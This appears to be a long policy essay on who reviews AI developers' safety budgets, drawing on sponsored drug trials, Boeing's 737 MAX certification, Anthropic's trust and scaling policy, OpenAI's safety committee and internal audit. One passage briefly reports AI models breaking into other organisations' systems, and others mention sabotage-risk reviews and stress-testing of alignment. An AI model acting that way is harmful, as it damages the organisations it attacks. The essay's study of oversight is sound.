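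Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60 out of 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 76 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first figure and low for the second.

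Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how researchers assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. The sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means hiding who gets which treatment, but their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. Companies mostly paying for studies of products they already expect to work could explain the favourable results, but it can't explain why the conclusions departed from them. Bias could also enter through the choice of what to compare a drug with, and a reviewer who only checked that an AI developer had run its tests properly could miss a similar bias in the choice of comparison.

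Newer trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those that also had other funders. Highly cited trials may be unusually successful, so these percentages are a poor guide to trials in general, but the gap between the two groups is still informative.

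Industry sponsorship does not always go with larger reported benefits. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that animal studies of these cholesterol drugs reported larger benefits when industry had not sponsored them. The conclusions still followed the usual pattern, favouring the drug in 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies and 21 of 28 others, though that difference could be due to chance. A plausible reason for the lower industry estimates is that companies want accurate results when choosing which drug to take into expensive human trials. An AI developer may likewise want honest tests early in a project, when it can still change course cheaply, and become less keen on them as the launch approaches and D rises.

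The drug evidence is a limited guide to AI because most of it concerns whether products work, whereas a safety test looks for harm. On harms, Lundh and colleagues had only four papers, and their confidence interval of 0.64 to 2.93 means that sponsorship could have made products look safer, less safe or neither. The review is good evidence that a sponsor's interests can affect research that looks honest, but we can't use it to estimate how large the effect would be in AI safety testing.

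### Aircraft inspectors on Boeing's payroll

Boeing is a closer comparison because its employees were checking safety. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing paid and supervised about 1,500 such employees, and an FAA office of 42 to 45 people oversaw them. These figures come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people.

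Software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down and overpower other flight controls, was a major factor in both crashes. In 2016, after a test pilot had trouble with MCAS, one of Boeing's representatives asked what would happen if it activated repeatedly. Boeing looked into this, found no real violation of a requirement and made minor adjustments. Nobody passed the concern to the FAA. Several representatives also knew that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, with a result he considered "catastrophic". They didn't tell the FAA either, because no rule required them to.

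In November 2016, while the aircraft was going through certification, Boeing surveyed its representatives. Of the more than 520 who responded, 39% had perceived potential undue pressure, and 80% of that group had perceived it more than once. In addition, 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. People with complaints may have been more likely to respond, but even if none of the others had felt any pressure, the 39% amounts to about 200 people, or more than one in eight of the 1,500 representatives.

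Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, answered that 97% of the employees in the survey understood how to report undue pressure. His chief engineer said that Boeing trained managers on the subject and that the FAA had audited the company's response. These measures are reasonable, but knowing how to report pressure is of limited use to someone who fears the consequences. The FAA sent Boeing two letters of investigation about possible undue pressure, in June 2019 and March 2020, according to Claims Journal (2020).

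Pay was probably only part of the problem. Under an older system, many of the representatives were also company employees, but the FAA appointed them and dealt with them directly. Later Boeing appointed them, and they dealt with the FAA's engineers through Boeing managers. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that under the old one "we'd lose our livelihood if we didn't maintain the integrity" of the FAA's decisions. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that reviewers on a company's payroll can be fairly independent if someone else appoints them.

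Being paid by the government did not remove the pressure either. In a later survey of the FAA's safety staff, 56% of respondents in the certification service believed that outside pressure, such as from industry, interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the invited staff responded.

The case of Boeing's representatives is well documented because two planes crashed, so it doesn't show how often the same arrangement worked well. But the representatives had a formal duty to a regulator that could refuse to certify the aircraft, which gave them more protection than a safety team has when it reports only to the company's executives.

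### The case for self-review

Defenders of self-review can argue that s is much higher than 10%, and in the example it would have to rise only to just over 13%. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning to investors that failing to manage safety could damage its brand and finances. Anthropic also said that it might discover new abilities only after release and then have to withdraw or retrain models "at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Two customers accounted for nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue, and neither has a long-term contract, so frightening even one of them away could do a lot of damage. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Dario Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand.

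A company may also care about harm that costs it nothing. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company's legal form requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. If its directors treated 5% of other people's losses as the company's own, s would in effect rise from 10% to 14.5%, and looking for the hazard would be worth the expense. But the duty doesn't set how much weight each interest gets.

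All of this makes self-review more credible for harms that customers would notice and trace to the developer, but it does much less to make self-review credible for catastrophes. Anthropic acknowledged that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, so many victims might never receive compensation. The company also said that an incident at any frontier developer could damage the industry as a whole, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If so, rivals bear part of the damage to reputation from one developer's failure. Investors may not correct this either, since public shareholders will have no voice in how Anthropic is run, as the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) points out.

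Boeing shows that even a high s may not be enough. The 737 MAX cost the company billions of dollars (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*). The prospect of such losses helps only if the people making the decision expect them, and managers under pressure to meet a deadline may convince themselves that nothing will go wrong.

Another argument for self-review is that insiders know more. They know which parts of a model gave trouble in training, and they can ask colleagues about them. The Boeing case supports this: the company's own staff noticed the problem with repeated activation, while the FAA's office had only 24 engineers, some with little experience. An outside team with two weeks' access to an AI model could easily miss what an employee would spot in an afternoon. This is a very good reason to have insiders run the tests,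 but not to let their managers decide alone whether the tests had enough staff and time, or what happens to the results.

Developers can also point to decisions in 2026 as evidence that they don't always put the launch first. The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI held back a new model in late September after it did poorly in safety evaluations, and that Altman signalled the company would not go ahead with its stock market listing for now. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's October filing as ruling out a unilateral slowdown and playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, but a month later Anthropic postponed training its next model.

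The delays are less reassuring about how developers will act in quieter times. They came after AI models had broken into other organisations' systems, when politicians and customers were paying close attention and another incident would have been unusually expensive. A company also loses less by delaying when its rivals are delaying too. So s was high and D was low. The public can also see when a company stops a release because of a test, but not when it misses a hazard because it never ran one.

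The last argument is that safety staff would resign rather than hide a serious danger. Many probably would. Jan Leike complained publicly about compute when he left OpenAI. Wang and Soni report that while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, put the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Experienced safety researchers are hard to replace, so executives have to take the threat of resignations seriously, which makes it risky to suppress a finding. But that threat doesn't help when a test was too short to find anything, because staff then have no danger to reveal.

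A company may fail to act even on a clear warning from someone who has left. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the 737 MAX, told the head of the programme in the summer of 2018 that tired workers and schedule pressure were putting safety at risk, and he recommended stopping production. He retired early that August. After the first crash he wrote to the chief executive, and on 19 February 2019 he wrote to every member of Boeing's board. The directors never replied, and Boeing didn't slow production until April, weeks after the second crash. The House committee later found no evidence that the factory's problems had contributed to either crash, but the directors couldn't have known that in February.

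## Boards, trusts and safety committees as reviewers

In February 2019, a man asked Boeing's directors to slow production. They had the authority to do so but never answered him. The boards of AI developers have similar authority over their executives, and some developers have added a trust or a safety committee. The published rules for these bodies mostly cover releases and risk assessments and rarely mention budgets, so it takes some research to tell whether a given body approves the safety budget, sees it or can change it. Anthropic has published the most about its arrangements, partly because a company has to file a prospectus before it sells shares to the public.

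### Anthropic's trust and its founders

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic created to protect its public mission, can elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. It holds this power through a special share, called Class T. Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that the share gives the trust no claim on profits and generally no vote on anything else. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and the trust's arrangements insulate them from any financial interest in the company.

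In late 2023 the trust chose only one of Anthropic's five directors, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. Anthropic announced in 2026 that the trust had reached a majority of the board by appointing Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

The seven co-founders make the final decision on most other matters. They jointly own a company that holds a single "Class F" share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Each founder still at Anthropic has one vote on how to cast the share's votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that a majority decides, so any four of the seven can outvote all the public shareholders combined. The Los Angeles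 Times reports that the arrangement ends about three years after the number of founders at the company falls below three.

The trust has no direct authority over the chief executive. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President", and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found no such power in the 2026 prospectus. Trustees who wanted a new chief executive or a bigger safety budget would have to persuade the four directors they elected or replace them with people who agreed. Those directors also have to consider shareholders, so even one the trust chose for caring about safety may vote against the trustees' wishes.

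The founders can also abolish the trust if all seven agree and shareholders with voting rights approve by majority vote, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that in a fight over whether to delay a model for more tests, the founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their rights. Mowshowitz read the prospectus similarly.

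Anthropic planned to give employees a class of shares that votes only on certain limited matters. Their votes presumably count for more in a decision to dissolve the trust than in ordinary decisions, because otherwise the founders could dissolve it with their 50.1% and wouldn't need allies. But employees have a lot of money at stake. NPR puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion. The founders have reduced their personal stake by pledging 80% of their equity to charity. Each of them holds more than $20 billion, however, so the remaining fifth is still worth over $4 billion.

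Unanimity among seven people is hard to get, and one founder who sided with the trustees could save the trust. But these seven left OpenAI together and have stayed united since. The Los Angeles Times described it as unclear what would happen if the trust's directors tried to correct founders who had lost their devotion to safety. Much might depend on who moved first, since the trustees could install new directors before the founders organised a vote.

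None of the trust's published powers covers the safety budget directly. The board has more control over it because it would normally approve the annual budget. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. The committee's members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House, according to Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?*. Neither works for the chief executive, so the committee could review total safety spending, but Reuters doesn't report that it does.

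Anthropic also put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating and corporate governance committee. Nasdaq normally requires that committee's members to be independent, but it exempts companies controlled by a single holder, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. Nominating committees often recommend who sits on a board's other committees. If Anthropic's does, an executive has some say over who reviews safety, although the trust still elects the majority of the board.

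### What the Responsible Scaling Officer answers for

Anthropic makes one person responsible for safety resources. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, requires a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees how the company carries out the policy, including "the allocation of sufficient resources". This duty appears in earlier versions and in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

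The duty covers only resources for this policy, which deals only with catastrophic risks, so a team that studied how chatbots affect vulnerable users would fall outside it. Anthropic sets no amount and no method for working out what is sufficient. The officer decides what is sufficient and also makes the judgment calls about what the policy means.

The officer also approves decisions to develop and release models. This could be a strength, because an officer who thinks a red team had too little time can refuse to approve the release. But the officer is a senior member of the management whose decisions need review. The first two officers, Sam McCandlish and then Jared Kaplan, who took over in October 2024, were both co-founders. A founder has excellent access and real power, but clearly fails the tests of appointment and pay.

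A change elsewhere in the policy probably matters more for budgets. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Under that rule, an executive who underfunded the safeguards team would also have delayed the next model. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now treats many of its safety plans as public goals that it grades itself on. Missing a goal is embarrassing but doesn't stop the next model, so the executive has less reason to fund the team well.

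In October 2024 Anthropic reported on how well it had followed the policy in the first year (Anthropic, 2026). It had completed its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and some of them lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. The company judged that this posed minimal risk and extended the interval between evaluations to six months so that its teams wouldn't have to rush. That may have been a sensible change, but more staff or compute might also have avoided the rush, and Anthropic was choosing between spending more and relaxing a deadline it had set for itself.

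The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let staff anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer if they thought the company was breaking its own rules. Version 3.4 also lets them report to other people, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, staff can take it to a member of the board.

This gives a safety team an indirect way to challenge a refusal. If the head of the red team in the invented case worked under Anthropic's policy, she could argue that four days for a three-week test was not a sufficient allocation and report it as a possible breach. The company would have to investigate, and the board would hear about her report in a quarterly update even if the investigators disagreed with her. But few people are likely to accuse a co-founder of breaking the safety policy over a dispute about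 chips, especially when nobody has defined "sufficient".

An outside firm is also supposed to check about once a year whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The firm does not assess outcomes, so it could confirm that an officer was overseeing resources without asking whether those resources were enough.

### When the board and the trust see a Risk Report

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers what the company's models can do, which protections are in place and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Company specialists write the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with any development or release that depends on it. They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the trust.

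Directors and trustees therefore normally learn of a decision after executives have made it. The internal criticism may be the most useful thing they get, because it could include a complaint about a shortened test. But the head of the red team in the invented case needed someone to act before 1 June. Risk Reports also don't come out with every release. Anthropic promises a separate analysis only when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or starts using a much riskier one internally.

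An exception applies when a major part of the case for going ahead is that the model adds little danger because other companies' models would pose the same risk anyway. Anthropic's board and trust must then both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic is right to guard against this argument, since any developer in a race can use it. But executives decide how heavily their case relies on it. A company that believed its rivals made caution pointless could instead describe its own safeguards as adequate, and then it wouldn't need the approval.

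In April 2026, the trust gained the power to require Anthropic to arrange an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report. Anthropic selects the reviewers, but it must consult the board and get the trust's approval. It must now also brief the trust regularly on training, tests and protections. Before this, the trust's influence came mainly through the directors it elected.

With these powers the trustees can get an expert opinion without persuading the chief executive that they need one. For example, they could request a review of the report's section on cyberattacks if they suspected that the tests had been too short. An outside reviewer has to comment on the company's reasoning and recommend ways to reduce risk, which could include adding staff. But a trustee reading the report might not suspect a problem, because the report doesn't have to include staff, compute or days of testing.

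Beside each major evaluation in its report, Anthropic could easily state how much time and compute the team asked for and how much it got. The board, the trust and the 200 or more employees who receive the full report could see these figures. The company could redact them from the public version if they revealed too much to competitors.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's safety committee has a more explicit power to stop a release. OpenAI set it up in May 2024, the month it disbanded Superalignment. Sam Altman was a member until that September. OpenAI then made it an independent board committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, with authority to delay a model until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

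The committee's position became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by its charity, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, could have challenged this in court but let it proceed on terms published in Delaware's statement of no objection and California's memorandum of understanding.

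Under these terms the Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk or halt a release even where the company's own thresholds would allow it. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board, not the company's, but may attend the company's board meetings and receive the safety information its directors get. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

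Another term requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security. The mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. This rule is stricter than the duty of Anthropic's directors, who balance mission and profit. It could matter a great deal for budgets, but it is unclear whether dividing up compute counts as a question of safety. A proposal to move chips from ChatGPT to alignment research concerns both safety and business, and if directors treat it as business, they can weigh profits as usual.

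The terms don't set a safety budget or expressly let the committee approve one. The committee can still influence spending through its power over releases. If it orders a safeguard that takes 50 engineers to build, OpenAI's executives have to find the engineers or hold back the model. This influence is strongest shortly before a launch. It would have done little for Superalignment, whose research wasn't tied to a release that the committee could halt.

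The committee is less independent than its place in the charity suggests. When the reorganisation took effect, every member of the Foundation's board except Kolter, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had a year, until October 2026, to have at least two directors who serve only the Foundation, which would be a small improvement.

The Foundation also received about 26% of the company. It can sell this stake to pay for charitable work, so a delay that lowers the company's value leaves the Foundation with less to give away. Its directors may feel this pressure even if they don't care about their own wealth. Anthropic's trust has no stake that could lose value, so it is more independent in this respect.

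Outsiders can't easily tell how often the committee has used its power, because a halt it orders looks the same as one executives choose. Either could have made the decision to hold back an OpenAI model in September 2026. OpenAI could help by publishing a yearly count of the releases the committee has delayed and the safeguards it has ordered, without revealing much about the company's models.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

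Google DeepMind described two internal councils in April 2025. Its AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, recommends measures against the risks of future systems as capable as humans. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, co-chairs that council with Helen King, who leads the laboratory's work on responsibility.

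These people know the work well and can probably get an answer to almost any question they ask. But they are Google DeepMind's own executives, so the councils are a form of management. The company hasn't said that either council approves the safety budget. The board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, is above them, but it also has to oversee a search engine, an advertising business and YouTube. Its directors probably don't spend much time on how many chips Google DeepMind gives its red team.

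Less is public about Meta. Its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 left decisions about risk to "senior-level decision-makers" within the company. Meta's board can't easily check Mark Zuckerberg, because he controls a majority of the shareholders' votes and can replace directors who oppose him. Activist shareholders who raised children's safety at Meta's annual meetings were apparently right about the risk, but they couldn't make the company address it. Reuters reports that Meta resisted them for years, and in August 2026 agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety.

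xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, has published the least. Its risk management framework of August 2025 gives responsibility for particular risks to individual "risk owners" and doesn't describe a safety council or a board committee. SpaceX's stock market listing in 2026 concentrated power in Elon Musk, according to Reuters, so a board committee there would face much the same difficulty as one at Meta.

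The independent board committees that companies promised in the White House accord could still do some good under a controlling shareholder. They might obtain information that executives would otherwise keep to themselves, and their members could resign publicly. But they couldn't expect to win a direct confrontation with that shareholder.

### Whether directors can judge a safety budget

Many people doubt that directors are the right people to review safety spending, because they know too little about AI and have too little time. Narasimhan, for example, also runs Novartis. Suppose a safety committee meets eight times a year for three hours. If it used all 24 hours to review 300 research projects, the number that OpenAI's chief research officer described ranking in 2025, it would have less than five minutes for each.

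Doubts about whether these reviewers know enough are also reasonable. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In 2023 its trustees included Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, who has since left. The current chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. The trustees could still be good at their job, but they would struggle to judge whether an interpretability team deserved twice as many chips.

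Directors may not need to understand how a model works to review safety spending. A drug company's chief executive has spent years deciding whether a trial was long enough to show that a medicine was safe. As a director, he can ask a red team that requested three weeks and got four days whether that was long enough. Setting the total safety budget is mostly a question of priorities, which directors deal with all the time, and they can leave the split between teams to specialists.

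The best argument for involving boards is that nobody else inside a company can overrule its chief executive. A head of safety can object, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer can withhold approval, but only directors can order the chief executive to spend more on safety and dismiss one who refuses.

OpenAI's board showed in November 2023 how fragile this authority can be. It fired Altman, saying he had lost its confidence. He returned five days later, after a campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, many of whom held valuable shares. Two of the directors who had fired him resigned. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, spent the weekend after the firing assuring investors and clients that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke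 with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she thought it could happen there too.

Hadfield seems closer to the truth. Anthropic's trustees can't dismiss anyone themselves, which makes a sudden firing less likely. But if their directors did dismiss Dario Amodei, the employees would have even more money at stake than OpenAI's had. They could also join the founders in voting to abolish the trust, whereas OpenAI's staff could only threaten to leave.

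Firing the chief executive is too drastic a response to a dispute about compute, so a board whose only other choice is to accept the budget will nearly always accept it. Smaller powers would be more useful, such as the power to add two weeks to a test, restore chips that another team took, or require the committee's consent for large cuts to safety. Staff are unlikely to revolt over a two-week delay, and directors who use these powers occasionally would find it easier to use them when a lot is at stake.

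Lack of time is therefore a strong reason not to ask directors to rank experiments, but they could probably still read a page each month listing refused requests and shortened tests. Neither Anthropic's policy nor the attorneys general's terms requires anyone to give them that page. The table applies the five tests to each body, and its "Budget" column covers the reviewer's own staff, compute and time.

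| Body | Appointment | Pay | Budget | Access | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees separate from management | No financial stake in the company | No public figure, but can require an outside review | Risk Reports, internal criticism and regular briefings | Elects and removes four of seven directors; no direct say over the safety budget |
| Anthropic's board safety and risk committee | Outside directors on a board where the trust elects the majority | No public detail | No public detail | Risk Reports, as members of the board | The full board can overrule executives; no known role in the safety budget |
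| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Part of management; first two were co-founders | Paid by the company; first two held large stakes | Depends on the company | Very good | Approves releases and oversees resources for the policy |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation, whose board largely overlapped with the company's in 2025 | The Foundation owns part of the company | No public detail | Safety information, and the chair may attend company board meetings | Can halt a release or require safeguards; influences spending only indirectly |
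| Google DeepMind's two councils | Led by the company's own executives | Leaders are employees | No public detail | Probably very good | Recommend measures and review projects; no known role in the safety budget |
| Meta's senior decision-makers | Part of management | Employees | No public detail | Probably very good | Decide on risk; no published account of how they set the safety budget |
| xAI's risk owners | Chosen by the company | No public detail | No public detail | No public detail | Handle particular risks; no known role in the safety budget |

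## Internal audit and budgets that management cannot cut

A monthly page listing refused requests and shortened tests would help directors only if they could trust its author. The executive who refused the requests has a reason to omit some, and the safety team has a reason to make every refusal look reckless. Banks have the same problem with reports about their lending and trading, and they usually have internal auditors check them.

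### Owners, specialists and auditors

Internal auditors usually work within the three-lines model, which divides responsibility for risk inside a company. The people who make and sell a product are responsible for its risks. Specialists in fields such as compliance and security support them and challenge their decisions. Auditors check both groups and report to the board. The standard version comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body. The IIA (2020) shortened the name from "three lines of defense" because managing risk also involves seizing opportunities.

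*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) proposes roles for staff at an AI developer. Research leads and product managers own the risks, and the executives in charge of research or products are accountable for them. The risk management and legal teams are the specialists.

Safety staff are harder to place. Engineers who build a filter against dangerous requests manage a risk directly, so they belong with the owners. A team that tests a finished model and objects to its release acts more like a specialist. Schuett advised against giving safety teams the specialists' duties because safety teams rarely saw themselves as responsible for risk management. That advice is now somewhat dated; by the end of 2023, for example, OpenAI had a Preparedness team whose job was to manage catastrophic risks.

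| Role | Staff at an AI developer | Part in the safety budget | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | Research leads, product managers, safeguards engineers and the executives above them | Request, grant and spend resources | The chief executive |
| Specialists | Risk, legal and compliance staff, and teams that test models before release | Advise on whether resources match the risks, and challenge cuts | Usually the chief executive, sometimes the board as well |
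| Auditors | The internal audit unit | Check how executives made their decisions and whether teams got what they expected | The board |

A safety team can't audit its own funding, however honest and expert it is, because it gains if the audit concludes that it needs more chips. It may also be tempted to report that all is well, because the executives under review will decide its next budget. According to the IIA, specialists are "never fully independent from management", whoever they report to. Auditors must also decline to give assurance on work they run or recently ran, so a red-teamer who moved to internal audit could not audit the red team's budget for a while.

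Schuett lists several well-known weaknesses of the model that critics found in banks: specialists were not independent enough of the people making the profits, lacked the skill to challenge them, and saw only what those people chose to show them. Sharing responsibility for a risk among several groups can also result in none of them taking charge of it.

There is also little evidence that the model works. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said that their organisation followed it, but the survey left out people who didn't know the model. Schuett found no good study of whether the model reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany, for example, managers whose units had been audited perceived a greater decline in risk than other managers did, though their perceptions may not reflect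 the actual change in risk.

### Schuett's case and its limits

In a later paper on frontier developers, Schuett argues that auditors would give directors a source of information that executives don't control. Directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. If a chief risk officer reported that a model's dangers were under control, the chief auditor could tell the board how far to trust that report.

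Auditors would also look for weak practices. They could ask why the company never tested for a particular danger, or challenge researchers who play down a worrying result because they want to release the model. They could attend meetings and interview staff to find out whether the company follows its safety framework or only completes the required paperwork. An employee with a serious concern could take it to the auditors without revealing company secrets to outsiders.

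Schuett's examples are about testing, security and safety frameworks, but the argument also applies to budgets. A company can follow every step of its framework but assign too few people to each one, which auditors would miss if they checked only whether the steps were followed.

In OpenAI's board crisis of 2023, directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information, which is the kind of gap auditors exist to close. But Schuett cautions that too little about the case is public to tell whether auditors would have changed anything.

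The first limit Schuett acknowledges is that internal audit can delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4. Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods, and that fixing them could have taken additional weeks or months. Schuett argues that such a delay can also benefit the company, and points out that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That example supports the case for auditors less than it seems to, because Alphabet's own shareholders bore the loss and auditors would matter most for harms to other people.

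Management can also capture the auditors. Auditors may officially report to the board while executives influence them informally, and in other industries people have complained that auditors act too late and side with management. Ambition could be enough to cause this, since a chief auditor who hopes to become finance director has a reason to stay on good terms with the chief executive, even if only the board can dismiss her.

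The last limit is that internal audit has traditionally focused on finance, and few people know both auditing and frontier AI. This matters less for budgets than for most safety questions, because comparing planned chip-hours with actual ones is close to what auditors already do with money. They would need help judging whether a refused experiment was worth running, which is much harder.

### Scope, staff, timing and secrets

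*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) addresses the practical questions that Schuett left open. Most of the authors are from the AI governance programme of Arcadia Impact, a London organisation. The paper discusses four choices.

Auditors can examine the model itself, the systems around it (such as monitoring and access controls), or the way people make decisions. A safety budget belongs mainly in the last category, which Gomez and colleagues rate as the cheapest and least disruptive to audit. They also warn that good paperwork can hide bad practice. The credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, but it had left known vulnerabilities unpatched. An auditor who found an adequate budget for monitoring would still need to check that the monitor was running.

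A company can employ its own auditors or hire an outside firm. In-house auditors know the company and keep its secrets inside, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm is quicker to set up and looks more independent, though the company must share more information with it. Companies can also switch later. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement, in which a permanent chief auditor brings in specialists as needed. This seems clearly best for a safety budget, because employees could trace the chips through the company's records while an outside researcher judged the refused experiments.

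Timing is a harder problem. High-risk areas usually get an audit once a year, but major frontier models come out roughly every 110 days, according to Gomez and colleagues, so an annual audit could come three launches late. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, but the red team in the invented case had less than a month before the release. Software could compare planned and actual compute every day, but it couldn't judge whether a refusal was reasonable. A team facing an imminent launch therefore needs a direct route to the board's safety committee, and auditors can check later whether that route worked.

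Deciding which secrets to share with an auditor is easier for budgets than for models, because a budget audit doesn't need the model weights, which are the most dangerous thing an auditor could leak. It needs meeting minutes, requests, compute records and interviews. Some of these would still interest a competitor, because a list of experiments reveals a research plan. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving each auditor only the access the job requires and keeping the most sensitive material in a secure room or system from which nobody can copy it.

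If a company withholds too much, auditors can give only "limited" assurance, which is weaker than the usual "reasonable" assurance, and should explain why. METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk relied largely on written answers, interviews and a checklist instead of the underlying evidence. That can work for checking whether an argument is coherent, but it would be a poor way to audit a budget, because the audit has to test management's account of who got what.

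### Whether any developer has one

In a later paper, which Gomez and colleagues cite in a 2024 version, Schuett concluded from public information that no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function. That claim needs qualifying for Google, because Schuett had noted in 2022 that all the big technology companies, including Google's parent Alphabet, seemed to have internal auditors, though these often neglected AI's risks to society. Google may therefore need to extend its auditors' work to those risks, while a younger company might have to create an audit unit.

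In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking developers' governance as a whole. Outside organisations mostly tested particular models or certified security. Since then, no frontier developer appears to have announced that its internal auditors review safety work, let alone the safety budget. A company could have auditors who do this without publicising it, but a developer that wanted credit for caution would have little reason to keep it secret.

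Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team does related work by trying to show how the company's alignment strategies could fail. An internal stress-testing team also reviewed the sabotage report that METR reviewed. This is real internal criticism, and Schuett compares it with work that auditors might do. But it concerns the technical case for safety, so the board can't learn from it whether another team received the computing chips it was allocated.

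The internal teams that six companies promised in the White House accord could become audit units, since they are supposed to report to an independent board committee. Their independence will depend largely on who hires the head of the team and sets its budget. If the chief executive does both, the company will have added specialists who are not independent enough to audit management.

### An audit of a safety allocation

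Gomez and colleagues describe how auditors plan their work around a company's largest risks. Their examples concern safeguards, but the method also suits budgets. A developer's board could, for example, ask its auditors whether safety teams received the resources they needed last quarter.

The auditors start with the company's list of known risks and trace each one to the people and money meant to control it. For the risk that criminals use a model for a cyberattack, they follow the steps by which it could happen. Someone has to test the model's hacking skills, build a filter, watch for misuse after release and respond to an attack. The auditors write down who is responsible for each job, and which staff and chips that person controls. They find that the filter has an owner and a budget. Monitoring has an owner too, but it runs on chips that the product team can switch to other work, and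 nobody is responsible for responding to an attack at weekends.

Next, the auditors compare the plan with what happened. The red team was due to get 900,000 chip-hours and used 540,000. The records show that 90,000 of the other 360,000 went unused because the team's own software wasn't ready. An executive moved the remaining 270,000 to a product launch. Only that transfer is evidence of a cut, and the auditors still have to find out whether there was a good reason for it.

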